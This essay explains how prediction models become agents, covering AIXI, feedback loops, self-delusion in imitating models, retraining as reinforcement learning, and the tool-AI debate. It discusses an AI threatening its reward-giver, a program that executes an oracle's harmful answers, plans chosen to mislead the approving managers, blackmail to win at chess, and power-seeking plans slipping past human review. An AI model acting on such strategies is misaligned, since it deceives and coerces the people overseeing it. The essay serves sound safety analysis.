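The most extreme version of forecast-and-choose is AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined by joining an ideal predictor to an ideal rule for decisions. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, first set out the idea, and Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes it as a single formula. It is easier to read in two parts, starting with the predictor:

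$$M(x_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,x_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The agent uses $M$ to choose its next action:

$$\text{next action} = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{x_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \big[r_k + \dots + r_m\big]\, M(x_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m})$$

In each cycle, the agent takes an action $a$ and receives $x$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r$. The current cycle is $k$, the last is $m$, and $1{:}m$ means every cycle from the first to the last.

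Each $q$ is a program that might be producing everything the agent observes, so it amounts to a complete hypothesis about the world. $U$ is a general-purpose computer that runs $q$ on the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards. The sum includes only the programs whose output matches both everything observed so far and the particular future under consideration. Each program has a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit program about one in a million. Simple explanations therefore count for much more than complicated ones. This sum is the predictor $M$ from Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, and it contains no preference for any outcome.

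The square brackets in the second formula contain the goal, which is the sum of the rewards from now until the end. At the hospital, the reward could be 1 on 1 July if fewer than 500 patients are waiting, and 0 at all other times. The rest of the formula is a search, in which each $\sum$ averages over what the agent might observe and each $\max$ picks the best action.

The order of these symbols makes this a policy. Moving every $\max$ ahead of all the sums would give the best fixed list of actions, which is the January plan. The fixed list can never do better in expectation than the policy, because a policy can prescribe the same actions whatever is observed.

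No computer can run AIXI, although increasingly long computations can approach it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, states that no other agent earns more reward on average across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI can still do badly in a particular environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a version that starts with a strong but false belief that any departure from some arbitrary routine will bring zero reward forever. It never departs from the routine, so it never discovers its mistake.

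AIXI's predictor is about as free of preferences about outcomes as a predictor could be, but this does nothing to make the whole agent safe. Hutter imagines a robot with AIXI as its brain and a teacher who hands out rewards, and mentions that the robot might manipulate or threaten the teacher for more reward. He considers such questions mostly unexplored. The threat would come from accurate prediction, since it may well be true that the robot will receive more reward if it threatens the teacher, and an accurate predictor would then give that outcome a high probability.

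Genewein and colleagues draw a practical recipe from the theory, which is to train a huge model to predict as much as possible, then add explicit scaffolding for planning and decisions. They leave open how closely today's scaffolds follow it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an approach from neuroscience in which a goal is written as a probability distribution rather than a $\max$, and actions are chosen, and beliefs updated, by minimising quantities built from surprise. An auditor who looked only for a line that takes the highest number could miss such a goal.

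### Fixed instructions and feedback control

A driver who watches the road is using feedback control, which means that each action depends on the measured gap between where things are and where they should be. The driver doesn't need to know exactly how far a turn of the wheel will move the car, because if it moves too far, the next turn can correct it. A blindfolded driver who has memorised every turn is following fixed instructions and can't make such corrections.

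Suppose the number of patients joining the hospital's list is typically about 20 above or below the forecast each week. Under the January plan these errors accumulate, and after 26 weeks the list will typically be about $20 \times \sqrt{26} \approx 100$ patients away from where it should be. The Monday program detects each week's error and, if there is spare capacity, corrects for it the following week, so by July only the last week's error of about 20 remains.

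The effect is much larger when every step has to succeed. Take a task of twenty steps, each with a 95% chance of success. The chance that all of them succeed is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

If a program notices every failure and tries that step once more, a step fails only when both attempts do, and the chance becomes

$$(1 - 0.05^2)^{20} \approx 0.95.$$

For a hundred steps, the same retry raises the chance that they all succeed from 0.6% to 78%, though the predictor is no better at any single step than before. This assumes that the program notices every failure and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as a first. If the program notices only half of the failures, all twenty steps succeed 59% of the time. The figure is also 59% if it notices every failure but half of them have a cause that would make any further attempt fail, such as a wrong belief about which theatres have anaesthetists.

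A loop can also take actions just to learn something. Suppose a private clinic offers to operate on some of the patients, and the predictor assigns equal probability to the clinic being fast or slow. Relying on the clinic would give a 0.30 chance of meeting the target if it is fast and 0.02 if it is slow, or 0.16 on average. Saturday theatres give a 0.20 chance, so they are the best fixed plan. A loop can instead send patients to the clinic for one week to find out whether it is fast. If it is, the loop keeps using the clinic, and otherwise it switches to Saturdays. Ignoring any effect of the trial week itself, this gives a 0.25 chance of meeting the target.

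An agent can explore without anyone programming it to be curious. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI explores when the knowledge is useful enough to be worth gaining, and stops once it is certain enough. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that a good probabilistic predictor can also estimate how much an experiment would reduce uncertainty, so an agent built on top of it could choose experiments. He would put a guardrail on such an agent, since an informative experiment may also be harmful.

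The record lets the program use the result of the trial in later weeks. The line "every Monday until 1 July" makes the program persistent. It tries again after each failure, unlike an adviser who gives one answer and is finished. If the line had been "every Monday until the list is under 500" and the target were impossible, the program would go on indefinitely.

These same properties make the loop hard to oppose, as the clerk who cancelled Saturday sessions found. The program responds to the clerk much as it would to a broken steriliser, since both appear in the record as cancelled operations. If the clerk writes in the record that the extra hours are unsafe, the note affects the program's choice only by changing the forecast. An objection can make an action less likely to work, but no rule in the code makes the program stop because of one. Someone can add such a rule, but they have to think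 of it, and the loop will shorten the list without it.

### Can a loop do more than its predictor?

In the spring of 2023, thousands of people tried Auto-GPT, an open-source program built around OpenAI's GPT-4. A user typed in a goal, such as ending world hunger, and the program repeatedly asked the model for the next task and carried it out. It often got stuck redoing the same steps or lost track of what it had already done, and many observers concluded that running a model in a loop can't give it an ability it lacks, such as thinking of a good experiment.

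This is partly right, because a program that chooses only from a list of candidate actions will never take one that isn't on the list. But more searching seems to help very little when the forecasts are poor. Zhou and colleagues also tested RAP, an earlier method that uses a language model as its own simulator in a search. For the smaller model, RAP slightly lowered average accuracy across their benchmarks, from 8.3% to 8.0%, while *Seer* raised it to 18.8%.

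But Auto-GPT failed partly because of its scaffold. Later in 2023, Voyager, a scaffold that had GPT-4 write code to play Minecraft, did much better at the game than Auto-GPT, and its developers found that removing parts of the scaffold made it perform worse. The twenty-step calculation also shows that a loop can finish tasks that its predictor would usually fail in a single pass. Even a very weak predictor can succeed if its proposals are quick to check. If each proposal has a 1% chance of being right and a test reliably identifies the right ones, a loop that tries 300 independent proposals will find a right one about 95% of the time.

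A loop is limited by its predictor, by what it can observe, and by how many attempts it can make. Programming is unusually favourable on the last two counts, because a test may take seconds and a bad change is easy to undo. Genewein and colleagues' list of current AI's feats includes translating Bun, a 500,000-line program, into another programming language in under two weeks. At the hospital, a change to the schedule may take weeks to affect the waiting list, and a patient whose operation was wrongly cancelled can't always wait for the loop's next attempt.

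## Errors a predictor makes when it acts, and how retraining removes them

A loop can make up for some of its predictor's mistakes by trying again. Two kinds of error are harder to deal with because they occur even when the predictor is as accurate about its training data as any predictor could be, so a larger model or more training data of the same kind would not help. These errors appear when a program uses a model that has learned what other people do to decide what to do next. The model must then continue a record that includes its own outputs.

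### Mistaking its own actions for evidence

Suppose a trader always knows from a private source whether a share is about to rise or fall, and so buys before every rise and sells before every fall. The trading records don't mention the source. A predictor trained on these records correctly learns that the trader buys half the time, sells half the time and always profits.

Now a program starts trading by drawing its actions from this predictor. It buys or sells at random, so it loses money on half of its trades. Yet after each trade the predictor assigns a probability of 1 to a profit, because in the records a share always rose after a purchase. The program's own purchases are no evidence that a share will rise. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to explain auto-suggestive delusion, in which a model treats its own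 actions as evidence of facts that only the original actor knew.

Language models can make the same mistake. If a model guesses that someone called Maxwell wrote a research paper, its next prediction is based on text that names Maxwell as the author. People who write such sentences usually know who the author is, so the model repeats the name with more confidence. At the hospital, managers might refer patients to a private clinic only after calling to check that a surgeon is free. If nobody records the calls, every referral in the records goes well, and a program that imitates the managers will refer patients without calling and still expect the operations to take place.

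*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows why a few failures may not correct this. In its simulation, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which machine is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model imitates the expert without knowing which machine is best.

Say it happens to play machine 3 and wins nothing. Losing is three times as likely on an ordinary machine as on the best one, so the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other machine, should fall to a third of what they were. But the expert would have been six times as likely to choose machine 3 if it were the best. A model that treats its own choice as the expert's multiplies the odds by

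$$\frac{0.6}{0.1} \times \frac{0.25}{0.75} = 2,$$

so losing on machine 3 makes it more confident in machine 3. In one run of twenty plays, the model chose machine 3 nineteen times and won five times. Machine 3 was not the best. Two of the three runs that Ortega and colleagues print got stuck on a wrong machine in this way.

Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which is what $\mathrm{do}(a)$ meant in the hospital forecasts. Write $\theta$ for what the expert knew, $a$ for the action and $o$ for what followed. The two ways of updating are

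$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a), \qquad P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The second leaves out $P(a \mid \theta)$, the term that produced the factor of six. The model can still learn from the results of its actions, but no longer from having chosen them. With this change, all three printed runs settled on the best machine.

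The remedy is hard to apply to real records because leaving out the right factor requires knowing what hidden facts guided the expert. If the expert is available, developers can let the model act, ask what the expert would have done in the same position, and train the model on the answer. Ortega and colleagues considered the problem open when only old records are available. They also point out that the error is small wherever the observations reveal most of what the expert knew, so it would be much smaller for a hospital that logged its telephone calls.

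### Expecting its own later moves to be poor

Douglas and colleagues identified the other error themselves and named it predictor-policy incoherence. A model makes this error when it chooses its present move as if its later moves will be as poor as those in its training data.

A three-round game illustrates the problem. In each round, the player picks a diamond or a heart. A player who picks three diamonds always wins. One who starts with a heart wins with probability ½, whatever they pick next. One who starts with a diamond and later picks a heart always loses. The best strategy is to pick diamonds throughout.

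Suppose the training data come from players who choose at random. After a first diamond, such a player picks two more diamonds only a quarter of the time.

| First card | Share of games | Chance of winning from there | Share of all games | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 won | 1/3 |
| Heart | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 won | 2/3 |

A program that chooses its first card by predicting what winners play will therefore start with a diamond only a third of the time. The predictor's estimate of the chance of winning after a first diamond is ¼, which is correct for the random players but not for the program. In every game won from a first diamond, the next two cards were also diamonds, so a program that copies winners will always play two more diamonds and win. Overall, it wins two thirds of its games.

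Forecast-and-choose does worse here if it looks only one move ahead. It forecasts a ¼ chance of winning after starting with a diamond and ½ after starting with a heart, so it always starts with a heart and wins half its games. Comparing all eight sequences of three cards would immediately reveal the winning one, but this is practical only because the game is short.

The hospital equivalent of a first diamond is a reform that pays off only if people carry out the later steps well. Moving all hip surgery to a separate site might clear the waiting list, provided that the hospital then recruits the right staff and transfers the right patients. If most hospitals in the records got one of these steps wrong, the predictor will give the move a low chance of success. The Monday program will then choose a more modest change, even if the program would have handled the later steps well.

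### Retraining on its own results

Suppose the developers record the program's games, train the predictor on those records, and have the program query the new predictor for what winners do. Each round multiplies the odds of starting with a diamond by the chance of winning after a diamond divided by the chance of winning otherwise. For random players, that ratio was ¼ to ½, so the odds halved. After that, the program plays the later moves perfectly, so the ratio is 1 to ½ and the odds double each round.

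| Player | Odds of diamond to heart | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1:1 | 38% |
| Program, first predictor | 1:2 | 67% |
| After one retraining | 1:1 | 75% |
| After two | 2:1 | 83% |
| After three | 4:1 | 90% |

After eight retrainings, the program starts with a diamond more than 99% of the time. Without retraining, it would keep winning two thirds of its games.

Douglas and colleagues prove that this works in general. If $\pi_k(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$ after $k$ rounds, each round replaces it with the probability of that action among successful runs:

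$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) = P_{\pi_k}(a \mid s, \text{success}).$$

As $k$ grows, the policy converges to an optimal one. The theorem assumes a game with finitely many situations, actions and rounds, a fixed starting point, and a yes-or-no reward that depends only on the final situation and action. The model must have access to the whole situation and learn the new probabilities exactly. The first policy must also have full support, meaning it gives every action a nonzero probability in every situation.

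The card game shows why full support matters. The forecast-and-choose program always starts with a heart, so it never generates records of how it plays after a diamond, and retraining can't correct its forecasts about diamonds. If it occasionally started with a random card, retraining would soon lead it to predict correctly that it always wins after starting with a diamond.

Russo proves a guarantee for a single round of imitating successes and leaves the convergence of repeated rounds to future work. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) had already proved convergence for an older reinforcement-learning algorithm with the same update, again assuming that no neural network approximates the policy. The guarantee is weaker when one model learns to pursue many goals on request and any run that happened to reach a goal is used as an example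 of how to reach it. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) shows that such methods become nearly optimal when actions have almost certain effects. When their effects are more random, a tiny change in the environment can cause a sudden change in how often the model reaches its goal.

Retraining removes delusion more directly. Once the program's own trades are in the records, half of the purchases in them end in a loss, and a predictor trained on them assigns a probability of ½ to a profit after a purchase. One round is enough in principle, since the program's choices are no longer connected to the private source. But the records must include the real outcomes. Ortega and colleagues imagine a language model whose text ends up on the web and then in the training set of the next model.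 Nothing in that text shows which statements were guesses, so the next model learns the old delusions as facts.

### The padlock and the noughts and crosses

Douglas and colleagues tested both claims on small models. In the padlock game, a player flips one switch at a time until fifteen switches match a secret code. Ten digits of the code are the same in every game and five are random. The experts in the training data know the whole code, so they open the lock in at most fifteen moves. A model trained on their games can learn the ten fixed digits but can only guess the other five. It still predicts with near certainty that the lock will open once it has flipped the last switches, because the lock opened when experts flipped them.

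The researchers measured this delusion as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, between the model's predictions of success and the correct ones. Before retraining, the divergence was 1.386, the value for complete certainty about an event with a true probability of one in four. It fell to 0.177 after the model was trained on its own games, with failures labelled as failures. The model's success rate at opening the lock rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. Retraining mostly corrected its predictions of success, and it still had no way to determine the five random digits. The experts' games were still useful, since a model trained only on random play opened the lock in 0.05% of games.

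The second experiment used noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), with 1 point for a win and ½ for a draw. The model first learned from all 255,168 possible games, most of them badly played. In each of two rounds, the researchers then asked it for winning moves against an opponent who moved at random, recorded 10,000 games and retrained it on them. When the model moved first, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.82 after the first round and 0.83 after the second. Its score when moving second also rose, from 0.62 to 0.68, although it had moved first in all the games used for retraining.

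These gains are in the direction the theory predicts, but the model still fell short of a perfect player, which would beat a random opponent almost every time. Its measured incoherence also did not shrink. In games where it moved first, the divergence between its moves when asked to win and its ordinary moves was 4.48 at the start and 4.63 at the end. The theorem guarantees a decline only in the limit, so this result doesn't refute it, but the experiment shows that play improved, not that the error disappeared. The model had 2.7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), whereas large language models have hundreds of billions.

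### Evidence from language models

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest later test, which concerns a related error. Language models received a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn they received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by the fifteenth turn even the best model in the first group tested got fewer than half of its runs entirely right.

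To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history each model saw so that a chosen share of its earlier totals was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more errors the model made at turn 100. The researchers call this self-conditioning. It resembles predictor-policy incoherence, because a model trained to continue text will continue a record full of mistakes as somebody who makes mistakes would. Scale did not prevent it, as models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a correct history but got worse after a faulty one.

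Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This is consistent with the idea that training a model on its own results removes such errors. But these models also worked without seeing their earlier reasoning, which may explain some of the difference, since hiding older turns from ordinary models helped too. The effect also seems to matter outside the laboratory. Sinha and colleagues reviewed other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and judged that something similar caused roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on a web-shopping test and 48% on a test of household tasks.

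Most of the evidence suggests that language models overestimate their own chances of success, whereas severe predictor-policy incoherence would be expected to make them underestimate those chances. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, and that several became more overconfident as they worked through a task. In *Blind Spots* (2026), the success rates that models predicted before starting programming tasks were 13 to 41 percentage points too high. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a Gemini model, after finishing its tasks, estimated its success rate at 77% when the true rate was 22%.

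That last result looks a lot like the padlock example, where the model expected the lock to open because it had made the moves that experts make. But these are self-assessments by models that have had several kinds of training, and flattery or a habit of sounding confident could produce the same numbers. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports one finding that fits incoherence better, which is that current agents mostly overestimate how long a task will take them, as they would if they were forecasting a slower worker. On present evidence, delusion is probably the more serious problem for language models, but neither error has been decisively tested at full scale.

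### Querying in a loop and training on the loop

The Monday program queries its predictor without changing it, so the predictor keeps its tendencies to misread its own actions and to predict poor follow-through. A long record may weaken them. After a hundred card games, a good predictor could infer from the record that this player always completes a run of diamonds. Some agents also store lessons from past tasks and look them up later. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) examines four systems in which the model stays frozen and behaviour changes only through such stored experience. As its title indicates, the agents don't always use that experience faithfully.

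Using the records for training is a bigger step, because it amounts to reinforcement learning. Russo shows this with a short identity. Let $w$ be the model's settings, $\rho(w)$ its success rate, and $\ell(w)$ its average error when predicting the actions in its own successful runs. Then, at the settings that produced those runs,

$$-\nabla \ell(w) = \frac{1}{\rho(w)}\,\nabla \rho(w).$$

The left side is the direction training moves the settings to better imitate past successes. The right side is the direction that raises the success rate fastest, and REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement-learning algorithms, follows it. The two directions are the same, but the step sizes differ. For a program that succeeds 20% of the time, the imitation step is five times as long. The match is exact if the developers collect new runs after every small update. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement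 Learning* (2026) derives the same relation for fine-tuning on successful answers.

This can happen without anyone specifying a reward or even discarding the failures. Suppose the predictor's supplier retrains it every year, purely for accuracy, on all the hospital's records, including those of the Monday program. If the program chooses by asking which actions come before success, the updated predictor moves it to the next row of the card-game table. The training is no longer consequence-invariant, because the effects of earlier outputs helped shape the new predictor. To prevent this, the supplier would have to leave out every record that the program influenced, which are its most recent and relevant ones.

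Retraining also moves the goal from the request into the model's default behaviour. Before retraining, the noughts-and-crosses model scored 0.57 moving first when it wasn't asked to win, and 0.71 when it was. After two rounds of retraining, it scored 0.77 without being asked, though its unprompted play when moving second did not improve. For anyone relying on a predictor to have no goals, this shift is more worrying than the higher score.

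Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might sometimes keep the errors on purpose to limit what powerful models can do. This would offer some protection, because a frozen predictor rates the first step of a long deception poorly if most people who tried one were caught, just as it underrates the first diamond. But it protects only against strategies that need several good moves in a row, and striking patients off the list takes only one. Delusion is harmful in itself, since a program that acts as if somebody had made the telephone call or checked a patient's allergies is dangerous even if it pursues no goal. The limit is also unreliable because a routine software update can remove it.

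### Whether written plans have the same errors

Whether requesting a plan avoids incoherence depends on how the plan is produced. If a second program proposes complete plans and the predictor scores each one, incoherence largely disappears. In the card game, the predictor gives three diamonds in a row a forecast of 1, because the plan already fixes the later moves and the predictor doesn't have to guess them. A plan request can therefore get the best strategy from a frozen predictor, which a loop that looks one move ahead can't do. At the hospital, this holds only if people will carry out every step. If the question is whether the plan will succeed once the board adopts it, the forecast has to allow for the chance that staff give up in March.

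A chatbot that writes its plan one step at a time can make both errors. It may avoid an ambitious first step because the writers it learned from seldom followed through. It may also guess in step two that the private clinic has a surgeon free, then base steps three to ten on that guess. In a feedback loop, it would at least receive the clinic's refusal on Friday.

Ortega and colleagues point out a further problem with asking what usually precedes success, which is that the question assumes success, and success is itself evidence about hidden circumstances. Suppose referrals are light in half of all years and heavy in the rest, and managers know in advance which to expect. In light years they run cheap evening clinics and meet the target 20% of the time. In heavy years they open theatres on Saturdays and meet it 10% of the time. Two thirds of all successes then involve evening clinics, so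 a plan based on past successes will probably recommend them. But if evening clinics never suffice in a heavy year, while Saturday theatres would work 30% of the time in a light one, a hospital that doesn't know which kind to expect has a 10% chance of meeting the target with evening clinics and a 20% chance with Saturday theatres. Scoring each plan with forecast-and-choose avoids this mistake.

Plans can also become training data. If a company collects the plans its predictor wrote, notes which ones worked and trains the next version on the successes, each plan plays the part of a single action in the convergence theorem. After $k$ rounds, the probability of writing a given plan is proportional to

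$$\pi_0(\text{plan}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{plan})^k.$$

A plan may work twice as often as the usual one but start out a hundred times rarer because decent managers avoided it. After ten rounds of retraining, it becomes about ten times as common as the usual plan.

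## What happens when a predictor is asked for a plan

In January, the hospital's managers could type any of these requests into a capable predictor:

- "Write the plan an experienced hospital manager would write."
- "Write the plan most likely to bring the list under 500 by 1 July."
- "How likely is the attached plan to bring the list under 500 by 1 July?"

All of them sound like asking for advice, but they differ in who searches for a way to bring about the outcome and how much searching they do. A simple way to measure a search is to count how many times it has to halve the set of possibilities, with each halving counting as one bit. Picking the best of eight plans takes three bits, and picking the best of the $10^{26}$ possible January plans takes about 86.

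If the managers ask the predictor what an expert would write, real experts have already done the searching. They thought of a few dozen ideas and dropped the ones that were illegal, cruel or likely to attract bad press. The predictor's plan is therefore no more strongly selected for a short list than an expert's own plan would have been.

If the managers ask for the plan most likely to succeed, the model or a program around it has to compare plans by their forecast results. This search may leave out many possible plans, but its only criterion is the length of the list on 1 July.

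When a predictor gives an estimate for an attached plan, it doesn't search over plans, because the people who drafted the plan did that. A committee that asks about four drafts and adopts the best adds two bits of selection, but a program that submits a million drafts and keeps the top one adds about 20 bits, even though the predictor still only makes estimates.

The wording of a request doesn't always determine whether a model imitates the plans people write or searches for a plan that would work. A chatbot trained on human text may respond to a request for "the best plan" with what a consultant would write. Asking for "the plan an expert wrote, which then succeeded" moves the model from imitation towards search. Decision transformers work similarly, predicting actions based on a target reward.

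### Google Maps and the planning Oracle

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that very capable AI could be fairly safe if it only displayed its plans. In 2012 he criticised the Singularity Institute, a group working on AI risk, for assuming that such AI would have to be an agent. His example, in the argument reprinted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), was Google Maps, which scores many possible routes and displays the best one for the user to follow, change or ignore. He called this kind of system a tool and saw no reason to expect it to trick anyone.

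He had sketched the program a year earlier in an exchange of emails with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The version in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) comes down to this:

```
for each possible action:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score   = usefulness(outcome)
report(the action with the highest score)
```

An agent would differ from a program that only plans in just the last line, where it would carry out the action. Karnofsky argued that nearly all software keeps choosing an action separate from carrying it out, so programmers can leave out the execution. If the program needs more data, it can display a suggestion for collecting them, and a person can decide whether to follow it.

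Karnofsky told Tallinn that the result would be enormously dangerous because it would help its users get whatever they wanted, though he expected it to be safe with well-meaning users who accepted checks on themselves. Tallinn replied that somebody could attach a trivial "master" program that keeps querying the oracle and carrying out the answers. In his example, the program queries the oracle for data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. The emails already contain both the plan request and the feedback loop, and Karnofsky agreed that adding the loop would probably be easy. Tallinn also worried about the prediction step, and asked what would prevent harmful side effects while an oracle worked on a really hard question.

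Yudkowsky (2012), answering for the Singularity Institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, called Karnofsky's proposal a planning Oracle and pointed out that no real program can loop over all possible actions. Even a route planner doesn't check every route. It might use a method called A*, which extends the partial route with the smallest sum of distance covered and estimated distance left. Faster variants guarantee only a route within a known factor of the shortest. Which of many nearly equal routes the planner shows then depends on the details of the algorithm. At the hospital, a thousand plans that are about equally good for the waiting list might differ greatly in how they affect patients.

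Harder problems require a more inventive search for solutions. Anyone can check a proposed solution to a Rubik's Cube by turning the faces, but Yudkowsky notes that it took researchers about 30 years of mathematics and programming to produce an algorithm that solves every position in at most 20 moves. A planner that improves on human plans would have to do original research like this, so it would need much of the ability that makes a powerful agent dangerous, even if it only displayed the plan.

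Reporting the plan is difficult too. If a user asks a chess computer why a move is best, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. The programmers may favour plans that people can understand, but they still have to define in code what makes a report good. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the commenter Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that the patient will soon die of it whatever anyone does, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

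Whether a program would choose such a report depends on what it forecasts. A comment on Karnofsky's argument distinguishes the effect of people carrying out an action from the effect of the program's displaying it. For a plan $p$, the two forecasts are

$$Q(G \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{staff carry out } p)) \quad \text{and} \quad Q(G \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{managers read } p)).$$

Suppose Saturday surgery gives the hospital a 0.30 chance of meeting its target if staff carry it out, and the hospital has no chance otherwise. The managers approve the plan half the time when the proposal is honest and 90% of the time when it leaves out the overtime bill. If the program forecasts what happens when staff carry out the plan, both versions score 0.30. If it forecasts what happens when managers read the plan, the honest version scores 0.15 and the misleading one 0.27. A search based on the second kind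 of forecast selects text for its effect on the reader, so it fails the listener test. The report to the patient would score well only on that kind of forecast, because it contains no treatment to carry out.

Programmers who want Karnofsky's tool should therefore have it forecast what happens when people carry out the plan, but it will then sometimes recommend plans that no hospital would approve.

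Karnofsky showed that choosing an action and carrying it out are separate steps, and that a system can search for the best plan without also searching for the most persuasive report. Yudkowsky showed that most of the difficulty remains after this separation, because the search determines which plan comes out and "show it to the user" doesn't specify a program. He also doubted that people would keep a human between the plan and the action, since most software, such as a car's stability control or a program that trades shares within microseconds, already acts without asking. But he allowed that a planning Oracle might be the best design, and admitted that he had made little progress in stating precisely what one gains by having a person approve each suggestion.

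### The argument from the space of plans

A later argument implies that approval gains very little. Raemon (2022), in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, presents it as a partly fictional conversation with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, in which they consider asking an oracle for a plan to cure cancer. It has four premises:

1. The number of possible plans is exponentially large, and nearly all of them fail.
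2. Most plans that achieve something hard do so by gathering resources or power, and by way of something that chooses actions for their consequences.
3. Most ways of gathering power are bad for people, because human values are complicated and it takes less information to describe a plan that ignores them.
4. People who read the plans can't reliably tell which ones are harmful, and would have to read a great many to find a good one.

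None of these premises is about an agent. If they are true, searching for a powerful plan is itself dangerous, even if the oracle has no goals of its own.

It is hard to dispute that nearly all plans fail, but this matters less if an accurate predictor can discard the failures. The claim that most successful plans gather power is much harder to assess, because "most" has no meaning without a way to count plans. The commenter tailcalled pointed out that if plans can be any length, we must give some more weight than others, and any workable weighting will favour simple plans. Another commenter, Dweomite, observed that every plan of the form "build something clever and let it solve the problem" has a longer counterpart that lists what the clever thing would have done. The claim about power is therefore most plausible for problems where that list would be enormously longer than the instruction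 to delegate.

The risk also depends on what form the answer can take. Tailcalled imagines an oracle whose answer has to be a mixture of chemicals for injection into cancer patients. In principle, the mixture could contain microscopic robots that seize power and then research a cure, but this would require a huge number of parts in exactly the right arrangement. A drug that kills the patient along with the cancer is a far more likely failure. If the answer is instead a program to run on a server, the program has to gain some influence over people just to reach a patient, and gaining much more is then a small step. Hospital managers can apply this by requesting a plan on a form with twenty-six boxes and ten permitted entries, which leaves much less room for gathering power than a blank page.

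Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, made the most influential objection. He replaced "cure cancer" in the argument with other tasks, including beating a grandmaster at chess, proving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous conjecture about prime numbers), founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument's structure stays the same, but it is clearly wrong about chess, since programs find superhuman moves without hurting anybody. A plan can't be dangerous just because the task is hard for humans, so Ngo asked why curing cancer should be more like taking over the galaxy than like chess.

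The commenter Zvi replied that a sufficiently general AI told to become the best at chess might well gather resources or get rid of its opponents. Martin Randall suggested that an oracle's plan for winning could be to ask the grandmaster about a trip to Madrid, to hint that it knew about an affair there. Ngo accepted that a highly agentic AI would behave badly, but thought this weak evidence about the task, since the same would be true of almost any task. He wanted to know how agentic the first AI able to do each task would have to be. Garrett Baker's explanation of why chess is safe seems right. A chess engine searches only through board positions, where its programmers can state the goal completely, so blackmail is not among its options.

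Ngo guessed that the argument would also fail for the Riemann hypothesis. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This supports the guess, since the request was for a proof and a computer could confirm that the answer was one. It is much weaker evidence about how agentic an AI must be to find such a proof, because Claude is a general model that its developers have also trained to act.

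Chess also shows how little a fixed plan can achieve against an opponent. Randall took one well-known opening and multiplied how often Black makes each of the six expected replies. Black would make all six in only about 20% of games. Even if every reply were 98% predictable, a forty-move plan would last to the end less than half the time. Chess engines avoid this by choosing again after every move. Plans for other hard tasks may likewise include instructions to ask the predictor again, or a program that does so, like the script that a text predictor writes in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*.

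Ngo's objection narrows the argument but doesn't refute it. The argument still applies to goals that are hard to reach honestly but that a plan can reach by acting on people. The hospital's target is such a goal if the managers make it ambitious enough.

### Reading the plans before using them

Suppose a program generates 100,000 candidate plans for the waiting list. Of these, 100 are good, 1,000 would probably work but do serious harm, and the rest would fail. A reader recognises every good plan and every failure, but misses 5% of the harmful ones.

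| Plans | Candidates | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 100 | 100 |
| Would work but do harm | 1,000 | 50 |
| Would fail | 98,900 | 0 |

The reader catches 95% of the harmful plans, yet a third of the approved plans are harmful. What matters is how the reader's miss rate compares with the ratio of harmful plans to good ones among the candidates:

$$\frac{\text{harmful approved}}{\text{good approved}} = 0.05 \times \frac{1{,}000}{100} = 0.5.$$

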